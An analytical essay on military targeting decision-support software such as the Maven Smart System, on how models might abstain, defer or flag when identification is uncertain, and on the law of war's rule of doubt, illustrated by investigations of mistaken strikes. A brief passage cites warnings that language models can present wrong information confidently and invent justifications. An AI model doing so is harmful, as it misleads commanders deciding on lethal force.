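# Teaching military decision-support models to withhold target recommendations when identification is uncertain

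## Targeting decision-support systems and the ways they can withhold a recommendation

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions to a person who makes the decision. Early versions predate modern AI and ran on rules that experts wrote by hand. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sorts the functions of these systems into describing, predicting and recommending. Describing means filtering and highlighting relevant information, predicting means forecasting events such as enemy troop movements, and recommending means nominating a target or a course of action. Most of the current debate concerns systems built on machine learning, in which engineers train a model on large numbers of examples.

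Targeting decision-support systems leave the decision to attack to a person, whereas autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack, but the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if somebody believes the output and acts on it. The distinction is not always firm, because the same equipment can fall into either category depending on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, where an operator orders the engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages by itself.

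Commanders have a duty to hold fire when they cannot establish what or whom they would be striking. Even if engineers can build a model that similarly withholds a recommendation when the evidence is thin, that behaviour may not last once a headquarters wants more targets in less time.

### One truck, from camera to commander

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a truck at dusk, standing two hundred metres from an ammunition depot with something long under a tarpaulin on its bed. The load may be rockets or a builder's pipes.

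A detection model first scans each frame of the footage for vehicles and draws a box around anything that looks like one. The same model or another one then classifies the object, giving it a label such as "truck" or "military supply vehicle" and a score for how strongly the image fits that label. The label is combined with other information the military has about that spot, perhaps radio intercepts or earlier footage of the same truck at the depot, and the software or an analyst nominates the truck for a target list. Blanchard and Bruun write that systems reportedly in use nominate people in a similar way, by matching data on a person's daily patterns to those of people already under suspicion.

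People then review the nominated targets. In the United States, *CJCSI 3370.01*, an instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, covers the vetting, validation and management of target lists. Reviewers vet a nomination by checking the intelligence behind it, and validate it by checking whether striking the target would be lawful and useful. A commander with the authority to approve the strike then decides whether to go ahead, and software may help again by ranking the aircraft or missiles that could carry it out.

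A model can withhold output at each of these steps, but the effect on the people downstream varies a good deal. If the detector draws no box, the analyst sees an empty field and can't tell whether there is no truck or one too blurred to detect. If the detector draws the box but the classifier leaves the label blank, the analyst can at least see that there is an unidentified object. If the software labels the truck but does not nominate it, the analyst can still see the truck on the map, though it isn't added to the list of nominated targets.

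Withholding uncertain outputs is dangerous when planners use software to help estimate who else is near a target. A model that leaves out every person it is unsure about will make the area look emptier than it is, and the estimate of civilian harm will be too low. The argument for withholding therefore applies to target recommendations but not to warnings that civilians may be present, which should appear on weaker evidence.

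### Planned strikes and strikes decided in minutes

Militaries divide targeting into "deliberate" and "dynamic". The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* adopted those terms to match Australia's allies, replacing the plainer "planned" and "immediate". In deliberate targeting, staff build a file on a listed target over days or longer. An ammunition depot suits this process because it will be in the same place next week. A truck that someone has just spotted is a dynamic target because it may drive off.

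For dynamic strikes, the US manual *JP 3-60* (2018) sets out five steps, which are find (notice something that might be a target), fix (establish where and what it is), track (keep it in view), target (choose a weapon and get approval) and engage (strike). Italy's reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), an earlier edition of the alliance's targeting doctrine, places positive identification (broadly, reasonable certainty that the object is a lawful target) in the fix step. A model that labels a truck during that step therefore contributes to the judgement on which the strike depends, with only minutes left to correct a mistake.

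The consequences of withholding a recommendation differ between deliberate planning and dynamic strikes. If a model withholds a recommendation on a building during deliberate planning, the staff can order more imagery and decide later. In a dynamic strike on a truck, the chance to act may be gone by then, so everyone involved has a reason to prefer some answer to none. This makes a withheld recommendation hardest to accept in dynamic strikes, even though identification is likely to be most uncertain there.

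### The Maven Smart System

The main current example of a targeting decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It came out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon initiative to bring AI to military users. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it shortly afterwards. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the software in detail, partly from Palantir's unpublished documentation.

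In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The inputs include drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) also lists troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains.

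Computer-vision models search live video and satellite feeds for potential targets and show them to the user on one map, each in a labeled yellow box. Human analysts are responsible for checking them. The user can select a boxed object and compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm ranks these options. The user can then order the strike and watch the result from the same screen.

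Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, add another layer. They let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, and a former chief technology officer for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that they can absorb thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. This adds a risk in the case of the truck at dusk, because the detector's uncertainty about a single blurred image can easily be lost when a language model condenses thousands of detections into a paragraph. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in its study of decision-support systems that language models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

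CSIS says that Maven speeds up targeting decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence is about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war cell supported by more than 2,000. The comparison does not show how often either cell picked the wrong object. CSIS also does not state the confidence a detection must reach before a yellow box appears, or explain whether a user can call up the cases that fell short.

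The customer decides how much human checking takes place between a detection and a strike. Rozouvan's *Special Report*, written for the defence publisher Janes, draws on conversations with Palantir staff in May 2026. It describes an arrangement in which an operator approves a target and the software handles the connection from sensor to weapon. In one example, a message goes straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. Palantir's UK defence lead said that a human remains in the loop and that the system can adapt to however much automation a military wants, within the law. Such an arrangement leaves very few people who could catch a doubtful label before the strike.

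A senior Pentagon official put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Most of that growth came during the war with Iran, in which a strike hit a school in Minab. Not all of these users choose targets. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a report on remarks by the Pentagon's AI chief, notes that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. On October 1 the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands its order covers.

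CSIS says the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what had been possible before. Stanley gave a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. The average is a poor guide to how long anyone looked at a particular target, because many teams work in parallel and planners may have listed some of the sites long before. Even a 1% error rate in identification would mean 130 mistaken strikes in a campaign of that size.

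The Pentagon has raised the ceiling on its Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, Vincent reports. On 25 March 2025, NATO completed its purchase of a version for its operational command, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (NCIA, 2025), a statement from its communications agency. Poland, the newest customer, signed a five-year contract on 27 November 2026. Its defence minister put the value at about $300 million, according to *Poland signs major $300 million contract with Palantir over five years* (The News International, 2026). *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) identifies the software as Maven.

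Ukraine has used Maven widely against Russia, but other European governments want their own systems. A November 2026 Reuters report, carried in The Jerusalem Post as *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, describes a German shortlist without Palantir, a French platform called Arcadia due in the field by mid-2027, and a Dutch plan to find a European alternative within two years. Several militaries are therefore about to write requirements for new systems, and could require from the start that these systems be able to withhold recommendations.

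### Thresholds, abstention, deferral and flags

A targeting model can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when it wrongly labels a civilian, a civilian object or a friendly unit as a target, such as by marking a builder's truck as a rocket carrier. A false negative occurs when it misses a real target. A false positive can kill the builder, while a false negative can allow a rocket attack that kills someone else. A model that never recommended anything would therefore be safe for the builder but would not help the people it is supposed to protect.

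The threshold is the confidence a model must reach before it issues a recommendation. Suppose the classifier gives "military supply vehicle" a score of 0.72 out of 1. With a threshold of 0.60 the truck goes forward as a proposed target, but with a threshold of 0.90 the same truck does not. Lowering the threshold catches more rocket carriers but also more builders, and raising it does the opposite. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other, so whoever sets it has to judge which mistake is worse. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use such software, and prepare to adjust its settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change. That is sensible advice, though it also allows commanders to lower the threshold.

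When the model's confidence score is too low, one possible response is abstention, in which the model gives no answer on that case. For example, a truck might stay on the map as "vehicle, type undetermined", but the software would not nominate it as a target or assign anyone a task. The drone observing it would fly on unless an analyst took an interest.

In deferral, the model passes the case to a named person, team or further sensor instead of answering. For example, it might send a clip of a truck it can't identify to the imagery analyst on duty, or request another pass by a second drone with a thermal camera. Deferral depends on the recipient having the time and means to resolve the case. If the analyst's queue already holds four hundred clips, the truck will be gone before anyone opens the file.

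A flag is a warning attached to a recommendation that the software still issues. For example, a truck may appear among the proposed targets as a military supply vehicle, with the note "low light, confidence 0.72" beside it. The commander can read the note and hold fire, but could also miss it and approve the target.

Abstention and deferral both count as withholding because the commander receives no recommendation. Flagging leaves the recommendation in place and relies on a busy reader to discount it. This distinction is easy to miss in a product description, where "the system indicates uncertainty" could mean any of the three.

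### Refusing a task on policy grounds

A model may also produce no recommendation because its developer has ruled out the task. The nearest public example is a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic, whose model Claude had powered Maven's language tools, had restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CSIS, the Pentagon demanded in 2026 that Anthropic drop those limits and accept "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", which requires defence vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

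Anthropic's limits ruled out whole kinds of use, but they did not prevent Claude from being used in Maven, where people make the decisions. A developer may set such a limit because it doubts that models are reliable enough for the work, but while it is in place, the limit covers every case of that kind, including those where the evidence is clear. Abstention, by contrast, applies to tasks that everyone agrees the model may perform, and it should end when the evidence improves. A model that abstains when uncertain should answer if given a daylight photograph with the tarpaulin off and rockets in plain view, whereas a model instructed to refuse all targeting work would still decline.

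An abstention for lack of evidence and a policy refusal can look identical on a screen. An analyst who mistakes an abstention for a refusal may reword the request until the model recommends a target. A military that wants a model free of policy refusals could train it to answer every targeting question, and so remove its ability to report that an image is too dark to identify a target. The software can prevent some of this confusion by displaying the reason whenever it withholds a recommendation. An analyst who sees "insufficient evidence" can send another drone, while "task not permitted" has to be raised with whoever wrote the contract.

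## What the law of war and military doctrine require when identification is in doubt

The main written rules on doubtful targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states. It allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on "military objectives". An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage.

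The rule of doubt consists of two provisions of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 50(1) requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using such an object for military action must presume that the enemy is not.

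Nasu and Watts (2023), in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, point out that Article 52(3) leaves out objects that are not ordinarily used only for civilian purposes, including means of transport. On that reading, the rule of doubt covers the driver but not the truck at dusk. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, take a broader view and consider it self-evident that doubt can also rule out an attack on other objects, especially where the case for attacking depends on how the enemy is using them.

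Article 57 covers every target, including trucks. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Article 57(2)(b) requires them to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

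The word "feasible" was a compromise. A 1972 draft made the duty absolute, and several government experts objected that no army could comply. At the later drafting conference, some delegates thought "reasonable" too subjective. States have since taken feasible precautions to mean steps that are practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. The Dutch military manual lists the relevant factors as the time and intelligence available and the choice of weapons and methods.

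Schmitt and Schauss add that the duty to verify continues after a commander has enough certainty to attack. As long as any doubt beyond speculation remains, the attacker must use whatever feasible means could resolve it. For example, if the possible target is a parked truck and a second drone with a thermal camera is free, the commander has to send the drone, even if the existing evidence would already justify a strike.

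### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states have joined the treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, so it did not apply as a treaty to their war in 2026. Customary law, which consists of rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, still bound all three. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a primer on that war, describes the treaty's core targeting provisions as largely customary.

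It is less clear whether the rule of doubt is part of customary law. In *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (Articles of War, 2025), Radončić and Stanley-Ryan conclude that most states and scholars accept a customary rule but disagree about its scope. Nasu and Watts call the question unsettled. They note that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study of customary law discusses doubt only in the commentary, not as a separate rule.

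Some parties to the treaty qualified their acceptance. When Britain ratified in 1998, it declared that the rule for persons applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. In 2001, France made a similar reservation about troops and the military situation. In their military manuals, Australia and Denmark refer to giving a person the benefit of the doubt, while Norway weighs the remaining doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

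### How much doubt is too much

Read literally, Article 50(1) would forbid an attack whenever there was any doubt. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, writes that no authority or scholar currently defends this reading. It would also be very hard to apply, because some doubt nearly always exists when the target is not in uniform. There is also wide agreement that speculation can never justify an attack. The drafters did not specify how much doubt between these extremes rules out an attack, and they rejected amendments that would have made the rule more specific.

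The British standard of substantial doubt falls somewhere in that gap. A British commander could attack despite a remote possibility that the truck is carrying pipes, but not if that possibility were serious.

In a manual restating the law of air and missile warfare, experts convened at Harvard instead applied the rule of doubt when the doubt would lead a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances to hold fire. This test is objective, so a commander who honestly believes that the truck holds rockets can still fail it. The result also depends on the alternatives. If the truck is parked and another drone is ten minutes away, a reasonable commander waits, but the same evidence might justify an attack if rockets are already being fired from that road.

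The two standards are closer in practice than their wording suggests, because Britain's provisos about troop safety and the military situation make its standard depend on the circumstances too. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting similarly calls for as much certainty as can reasonably be achieved, given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause.

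Another disagreement concerns civilians whose conduct is ambiguous, such as a man digging beside a road who may be planting a bomb or repairing a drain. The ICRC applies the rule of doubt to him. Schmitt has argued for the opposite presumption, reasoning that civilians who choose to act ambiguously expose themselves to the risk. That argument is weak for a man repairing a drain, who may not know that his work looks suspicious from the air.

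### The American position

At the drafting conference, the US delegation warned that soldiers risking their lives could not be expected to presume that an object was civilian when they were in doubt. Such concerns were among the reasons the United States did not join the treaty.

Pentagon lawyers still maintained in the first edition of the Law of War Manual, published in 2015, that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. They argued that such a presumption could demand more certainty than war allows and encourage fighters to hide among civilians, but they did rule out attacks based on mere speculation. Academics and members of Congress criticised this position for years, and in March 2022 the department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, promised a House committee that she would review it.

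On 31 July 2023, the Pentagon reversed its position and required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International Law, sets out the conditions. A commander needs an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is military, but there is no fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Being a man of military age is not enough by itself to make someone a target. A commander who meets these conditions and takes feasible precautions may attack despite some remaining doubt. When it announced the change, the Department of Defense stressed that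 commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance".

Opinions differ on how much this changed. Voss argues that the evidence needed for an attack is the same under both versions, since the old manual already required more than speculation. Commanders now start by presuming that a person is a protected civilian, whereas before they started with no presumption, and this may affect how they treat doubt. The United States had also accepted a presumption for civilian objects in a treaty on mines and booby traps that it ratified in 1999.

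Nasu and Watts think the Pentagon went too far, because the treaty's rule applies only once there is doubt, whereas the manual's presumption applies from the outset. They fear that soldiers will hesitate. In *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, a former military lawyer objects that legal advisers must now tell commanders to presume that a target is civilian, but cannot tell them how much certainty would overcome the presumption. Voss is more persuasive on substance, given how much doubt the manual still tolerates. The lawyer's objection remains unanswered, and it will be a problem for anyone who has to express the rule as a number.

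The 2023 text appears to still be in force. The *Expert Q&A* specialists cited the manual as current during the Iran war, and in late November 2026 none of the latest articles in Just Security's *Law of War Manual* archive reported a further revision. However, the Pentagon has cut back the work meant to support the manual. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gutted the military's programme for reducing civilian harm, and that US forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since. The backlash may lead to the programme's partial restoration.

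### Positive identification and near certainty

Commanders can require more certainty than the law does. They usually do so through rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use deadly force.

Positive identification is the standard that American troops know best. It requires "reasonable certainty" that a target, such as a truck or the people in it, may lawfully be attacked, but troops do not need to know the driver's name. Pilots in the 1991 Gulf War worked under a similar restriction, and the US military adopted the standard for ground combat at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. By 2019, American and allied forces used it widely.

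Schmitt and Schauss dislike the term "positive identification" because they think "positive" suggests a fixed level of certainty, when the law requires a level that varies with the circumstances. They also object that some rules of engagement use the term to impose policy limits stricter than the law, which confuses soldiers about their legal duties. Under such rules, a soldier can break an order on identification without breaking the law of war.

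The White House has imposed a stricter standard, near certainty, on some counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. The Obama administration announced the standard on 23 May 2013. Forces needed near certainty about the target and that the strike would not kill or injure noncombatants. Donald Trump introduced different rules during his first term.

In October 2022 Joe Biden signed a memorandum that again required near certainty on both points. The White House (2022) told Congress that the memorandum governed operations against terrorist targets outside areas of active hostilities. According to Kokotakis (2023), in practice this meant every country except Iraq and Syria, and operators needed the president's permission to strike suspected militants in the countries covered. Just Security noted that a strike in Somalia under this standard had still reportedly caused an unanticipated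 casualty, and that the president could override the rules without the public knowing.

On 30 January 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum, whose near-certainty rule had lasted a little over two years, and reinstated his own first-term rules. Those rules were still the framework when the White House sent Congress its *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), which does not state what level of certainty they require. In February 2025 Hegseth also signed a directive easing limits on airstrikes, as CBS News reported in *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Biden's rule would not have covered the war with Iran even if it had stayed in force, because it applied to terrorist targets and not to a war between states.

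### Self-defence and hostile intent

Troops facing an attack may act on less information about who is attacking them. American rules of engagement have long allowed force against anyone who commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent, defined as the threat of imminent force. When a man aims a rifle at a checkpoint guard, the guard has to judge whether the man is about to shoot, and the aimed rifle is strong evidence that he is. The guard does not need to know whether the man belongs to an armed group.

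According to the ICRC's commentary on the treaty, the rule of doubt covers people who have not committed hostile acts but whose status seems doubtful. Belgium and Britain proposed ending the protection once there were reasonable grounds to think that a person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected their wording, but Britain's later proviso about protecting troops has a similar effect.

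The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, would lower the required certainty in steps as the threat grows. In his example, a soldier sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat, the soldier should be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents before firing. Reasonable confidence is enough if they seem about to attack a similar number of people, and a reasonable belief is enough if they seem about to attack many more. Even a reasonable belief requires evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence against it.

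These rules do not remove the problem of identification, because soldiers can also misread conduct. A family driving too fast towards a checkpoint may look like attackers. The truck shows no hostile intent by driving past a depot with its tarpaulin tied down. If the crew pulled off the tarpaulin and raised a launcher towards a friendly base, the base's commander could order fire without establishing who owned the truck.

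### Schmitt and Schauss's sliding scale

Schmitt, a professor of international law, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, doubt that any fixed threshold can describe the law. They argue that the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty the law tolerates. In their account, an attack on a target that may have been misidentified is lawful when:

VDE × PDE > VUH × PUH

VDE is the value of the effect that the attacker wants, and PDE is the probability of achieving it. VUH is the value given to unintended harm to civilians or civilian objects, and PUH is the probability of that harm. They then break down the two probabilities:

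PDE = PTI × PKD × NKD

PUH = PTM × PKD

PTI is the probability that the identification is correct, and PTM is the probability that the target is a protected person or object. PKD is the probability that the attack causes the intended death or damage, which may differ between the two sides if, for example, a supposed bunker is really a flimsy house. NKD is how closely that death or damage is tied to the wider aim. Killing an insurgent commander, for instance, achieves little if a capable deputy takes over immediately.

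They offer similar formulae for later stages of the decision. An attack on a valid target is disproportionate when the expected civilian harm, Σ[VCIV × PCD], is excessive relative to VDE × PDE. VCIV is the value of each civilian or civilian object at risk, PCD is the probability of harm to it, and Σ is the sum over all of them. A precaution is not feasible when its expected military disadvantage, Σ[VNMC × PNMC], is excessive relative to the same expected civilian harm. A second drone pass, for example, might carry a small risk of losing the drone and a larger risk of losing track of the truck. Under this formula, a slight military disadvantage does not excuse a commander from looking again. A formula of the same form covers warnings to civilians.

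Schmitt and Schauss warn repeatedly against treating the formulae as arithmetic. They call them a "cognitive framework", describe their ideas as tentative and decline to name a level of certainty that would be enough. They write that nobody can put an exact value on a life or on the effect of an attack, though competent commanders generally have a sense of a target's importance.

Putting numbers in anyway shows why the warning matters. Assume that the truck is either a valid target or a civilian one, that the weapon works equally well in both cases, and that destroying a rocket truck fully achieves the aim. The first formula then reduces to:

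PTI > VUH ÷ (VDE + VUH)

If the commander values the builder's life and the destruction of the rockets equally, the identification has to be more than 50% likely to be correct. If the commander values the builder's life nine times as much, it has to be more than 90% likely. But if the commander values destroying the rockets four times as much as the builder's life, anything above 20% is enough, and the strike could go ahead even if the truck is probably civilian.

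Schmitt and Schauss say speculation is never enough, but a one-in-five chance based on real evidence is more than speculation. Haque's earlier proposal would prevent this result, because his minimum applies however valuable the target is. He also holds that killing an innocent person is worse than sparing someone who may later kill one. Schmitt and Schauss reply that this brings moral philosophy into the law.

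Corn (2012), in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, proposes another alternative, borrowed from American law on police searches, in which the information required rises with the consequences of a mistake. Soldiers could attack an obvious enemy target, such as a military vehicle, on reasonable suspicion. A normally civilian object would require probable cause, and a civilian thought to be taking part in the fighting would have to be more likely than not a lawful target. Named tiers are easier to teach than a formula but less sensitive to the particular case.

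The comparison with proportionality is also open to question. The proportionality rule balances military advantage against incidental harm to civilians near a valid target. In a case of mistaken identity, the attack is aimed at the civilian, and Article 50(1) contains no exception for valuable targets. Delegates at the drafting conference complained that proportionality required comparing things with no common measure, and here the attacker would assign both values.

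The idea of a sliding scale still has solid support. Norway's manual, the ICRC's guidance and the 2023 American manual all let the required certainty vary with the circumstances, and the American manual expressly counts the expected military advantage as one of them. But the scale has no firm minimum, which matters most when a commander badly wants the target.

### The practice of declining to attack

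Despite the disagreement about thresholds, the treaty and the American manual describe much the same practice for declining to attack. The practice consists of a default, a burden of proof, a duty to look again, a duty to stop if the facts change, and a responsible person.

By default, a person or object is protected. If the evidence runs out, or nobody reaches a decision, there is no attack.

The attacker bears the burden of proof, so a builder does not have to show that his truck is carrying pipes. *Expert Q&A* applies the same principle to oil facilities, where the attacker must show from reliable and specific information that the site is a military objective. Proof is looser here than in a courtroom, and a footnote in the American manual warns against reading complex rules of evidence into the presumption of civilian status.

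The duty to look again means taking feasible precautions to reduce the remaining doubt. The manual's examples include reviewing the information's reliability, checking the location against no-strike lists and gathering more imagery. For a model that withholds a recommendation, the closest equivalent is to defer to an analyst or another sensor.

The duty to stop continues after a commander approves the strike. If the drone films the driver unloading pipes while the aircraft is on its way, those in control of the attack must call it off. American commanders should also review approved targets at reasonable intervals, and when new information arrives, in case the enemy has stopped using a site.

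Finally, a person must be accountable for the decision. Article 57 places the duty to verify on those who plan or decide on an attack, and the American manual requires commanders to hold an honest belief about the target. Their decisions are judged on the information available at the time. A commander who has taken feasible steps to verify a target may therefore act lawfully on a file even if someone else has removed any mention of doubt from it.

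## What investigations of mistaken strikes show about failures to hold fire

A commander can hold fire on a doubtful target only if they learn of the doubt in time. American investigators have examined how doubts failed to reach commanders before four mistaken attacks: on an airliner over the Persian Gulf in 1988, on two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, on a convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 and on a car in Kabul in 2021. A model with a confidence threshold might have helped in some of these cases, but in others the doubt was lost at a stage that no threshold would cover.

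### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing about 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, and both military and civilian aircraft used the Bandar Abbas airfield. Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the seven-minute flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

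The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays their course, speed, altitude and transponder code. Its data were correct. They showed the airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned airway, with a code only in the mode that civilian aircraft use. But soon after take-off, the operator responsible for identification saw a military code, associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, on a separate readout. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left that readout pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large display.

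In the last minute before launch, the petty officer who coordinated tactical information called out that the aircraft was descending, although his console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists who advised Fogarty suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit what they expect. The ship's senior air-warfare officer passed the reports to the captain, Will Rogers, without checking his own console. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone.

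*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history published by the US Navy, instead attributes the mistake to a change of track numbers. According to this account, the computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to an American jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about the old number, the crew correctly described the jet instead of the airliner. Fogarty's timeline gives this some support. It records an operator briefly calling up the old number for an aircraft 110 miles away at 448 knots, and one crew member later remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots, when its speed was about 380. But a single mix-up does not easily explain why the petty officer kept reporting a descent.

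The crew had several reasons to doubt that the aircraft was a fighter. They detected no radar emissions from it, so Rogers held fire at 20 miles, where he had told his superiors he would engage. About three minutes before the launch, an officer said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. Rogers acknowledged the warning, but nobody followed it up. The crew had also checked the airline schedule, but the flight was 27 minutes late.

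Both Rogers and Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander who agreed to the attack, could have stopped it. Less told the ship to warn the aircraft first, but he had no live data link for checking the identification.

David Carlson, captain of the frigate Sides, was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and had a data link to it. In a case study from the U.S. Naval Institute, he recalls judging the aircraft no threat because it was climbing, slow and silent, and because no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. When he heard that Rogers intended to fire, he went through the evidence again and concluded that the crew of the more advanced cruiser must know something he did not. He never radioed his assessment. Meanwhile, two of his crew had recognised the transponder code as a pilgrim flight's. They remembered telling the officer in charge of tactics, who did not remember hearing it.

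Cox writes that Carlson took the aircraft for an airliner, but by his own account Carlson thought it was a harmless F-14. Carlson is not a neutral witness, because he later attacked the Vincennes in print for its aggressiveness (Los Angeles Times, *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*). However, Fogarty had already recorded Carlson's judgement within weeks of the shootdown.

A model working only from the Aegis data would probably have withheld the F-14 label. That might not have saved the airliner, because an operator had already labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy" before the military code appeared. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft like an F-14. This default reverses the rule of doubt, so the aircraft would remain a target even if a model abstained. Crowe probably overstated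 the point, since Rogers did wait when he saw no radar emissions. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Even so, abstention reliably protects an airliner only if the crew holds fire on unknown aircraft by default.

Fogarty recommended a study of combat stress and an option to show altitude on the large display. He also wanted the separate readout to follow whichever aircraft the operator had selected, and crews to train with airliners among the simulated attackers. Crowe added that a senior officer should confirm any report that changes the tactical picture just before firing. These measures would help accurate data reach the captain, but Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement.

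### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. The error in both cases was in the system's classification, unlike on the Vincennes, where the crew misread correct data.

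Although Patriot can let an operator give the firing order, the board described the way crews operated it in Iraq as largely automatic, and the Army had trained them to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow. But the Army conceded in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had eroded the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

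The crews also had few ways to discover a mistake. Friendly aircraft were supposed to identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal, but the equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. An aircraft's failure to answer was therefore weak evidence that it was hostile. Links to other radars were so limited that a battery could be "very much alone". If a model had deferred a doubtful case, there would have been almost nobody to refer it to.

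The Patriot crews in Iraq faced nine enemy ballistic missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights. A classifier that caught every missile but mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. With the same error rates, almost every alarm would be correct in a war with many missiles and few friendly aircraft. A model tuned for that war would be far too confident in Iraq, and its mistakes could pass a high confidence threshold. Two of Patriot's 11 actual engagements were against friendly aircraft, which matches the 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported.

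The board cautioned that it often had too little data to establish exactly what went wrong. It recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training, along with better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft. A confidence threshold would have helped only if the software's confidence fell when an aircraft looked like a missile. Requiring confirmation from a second, independent sensor would have been safer, but it depends on links that the batteries lacked. More operator control also has limits, because people may accept a wrong label even when they have authority to reject it. Researchers later studied this problem in experiments on automation bias.

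### The Uruzgan convoy, 2010

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters fired on three vehicles in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province. They killed up to 23 civilians and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). A US special forces team nearby believed the vehicles were bringing insurgents to attack it. The team could not see the convoy and relied on a Predator drone crew in Nevada, which received typed messages from video analysts in Florida.

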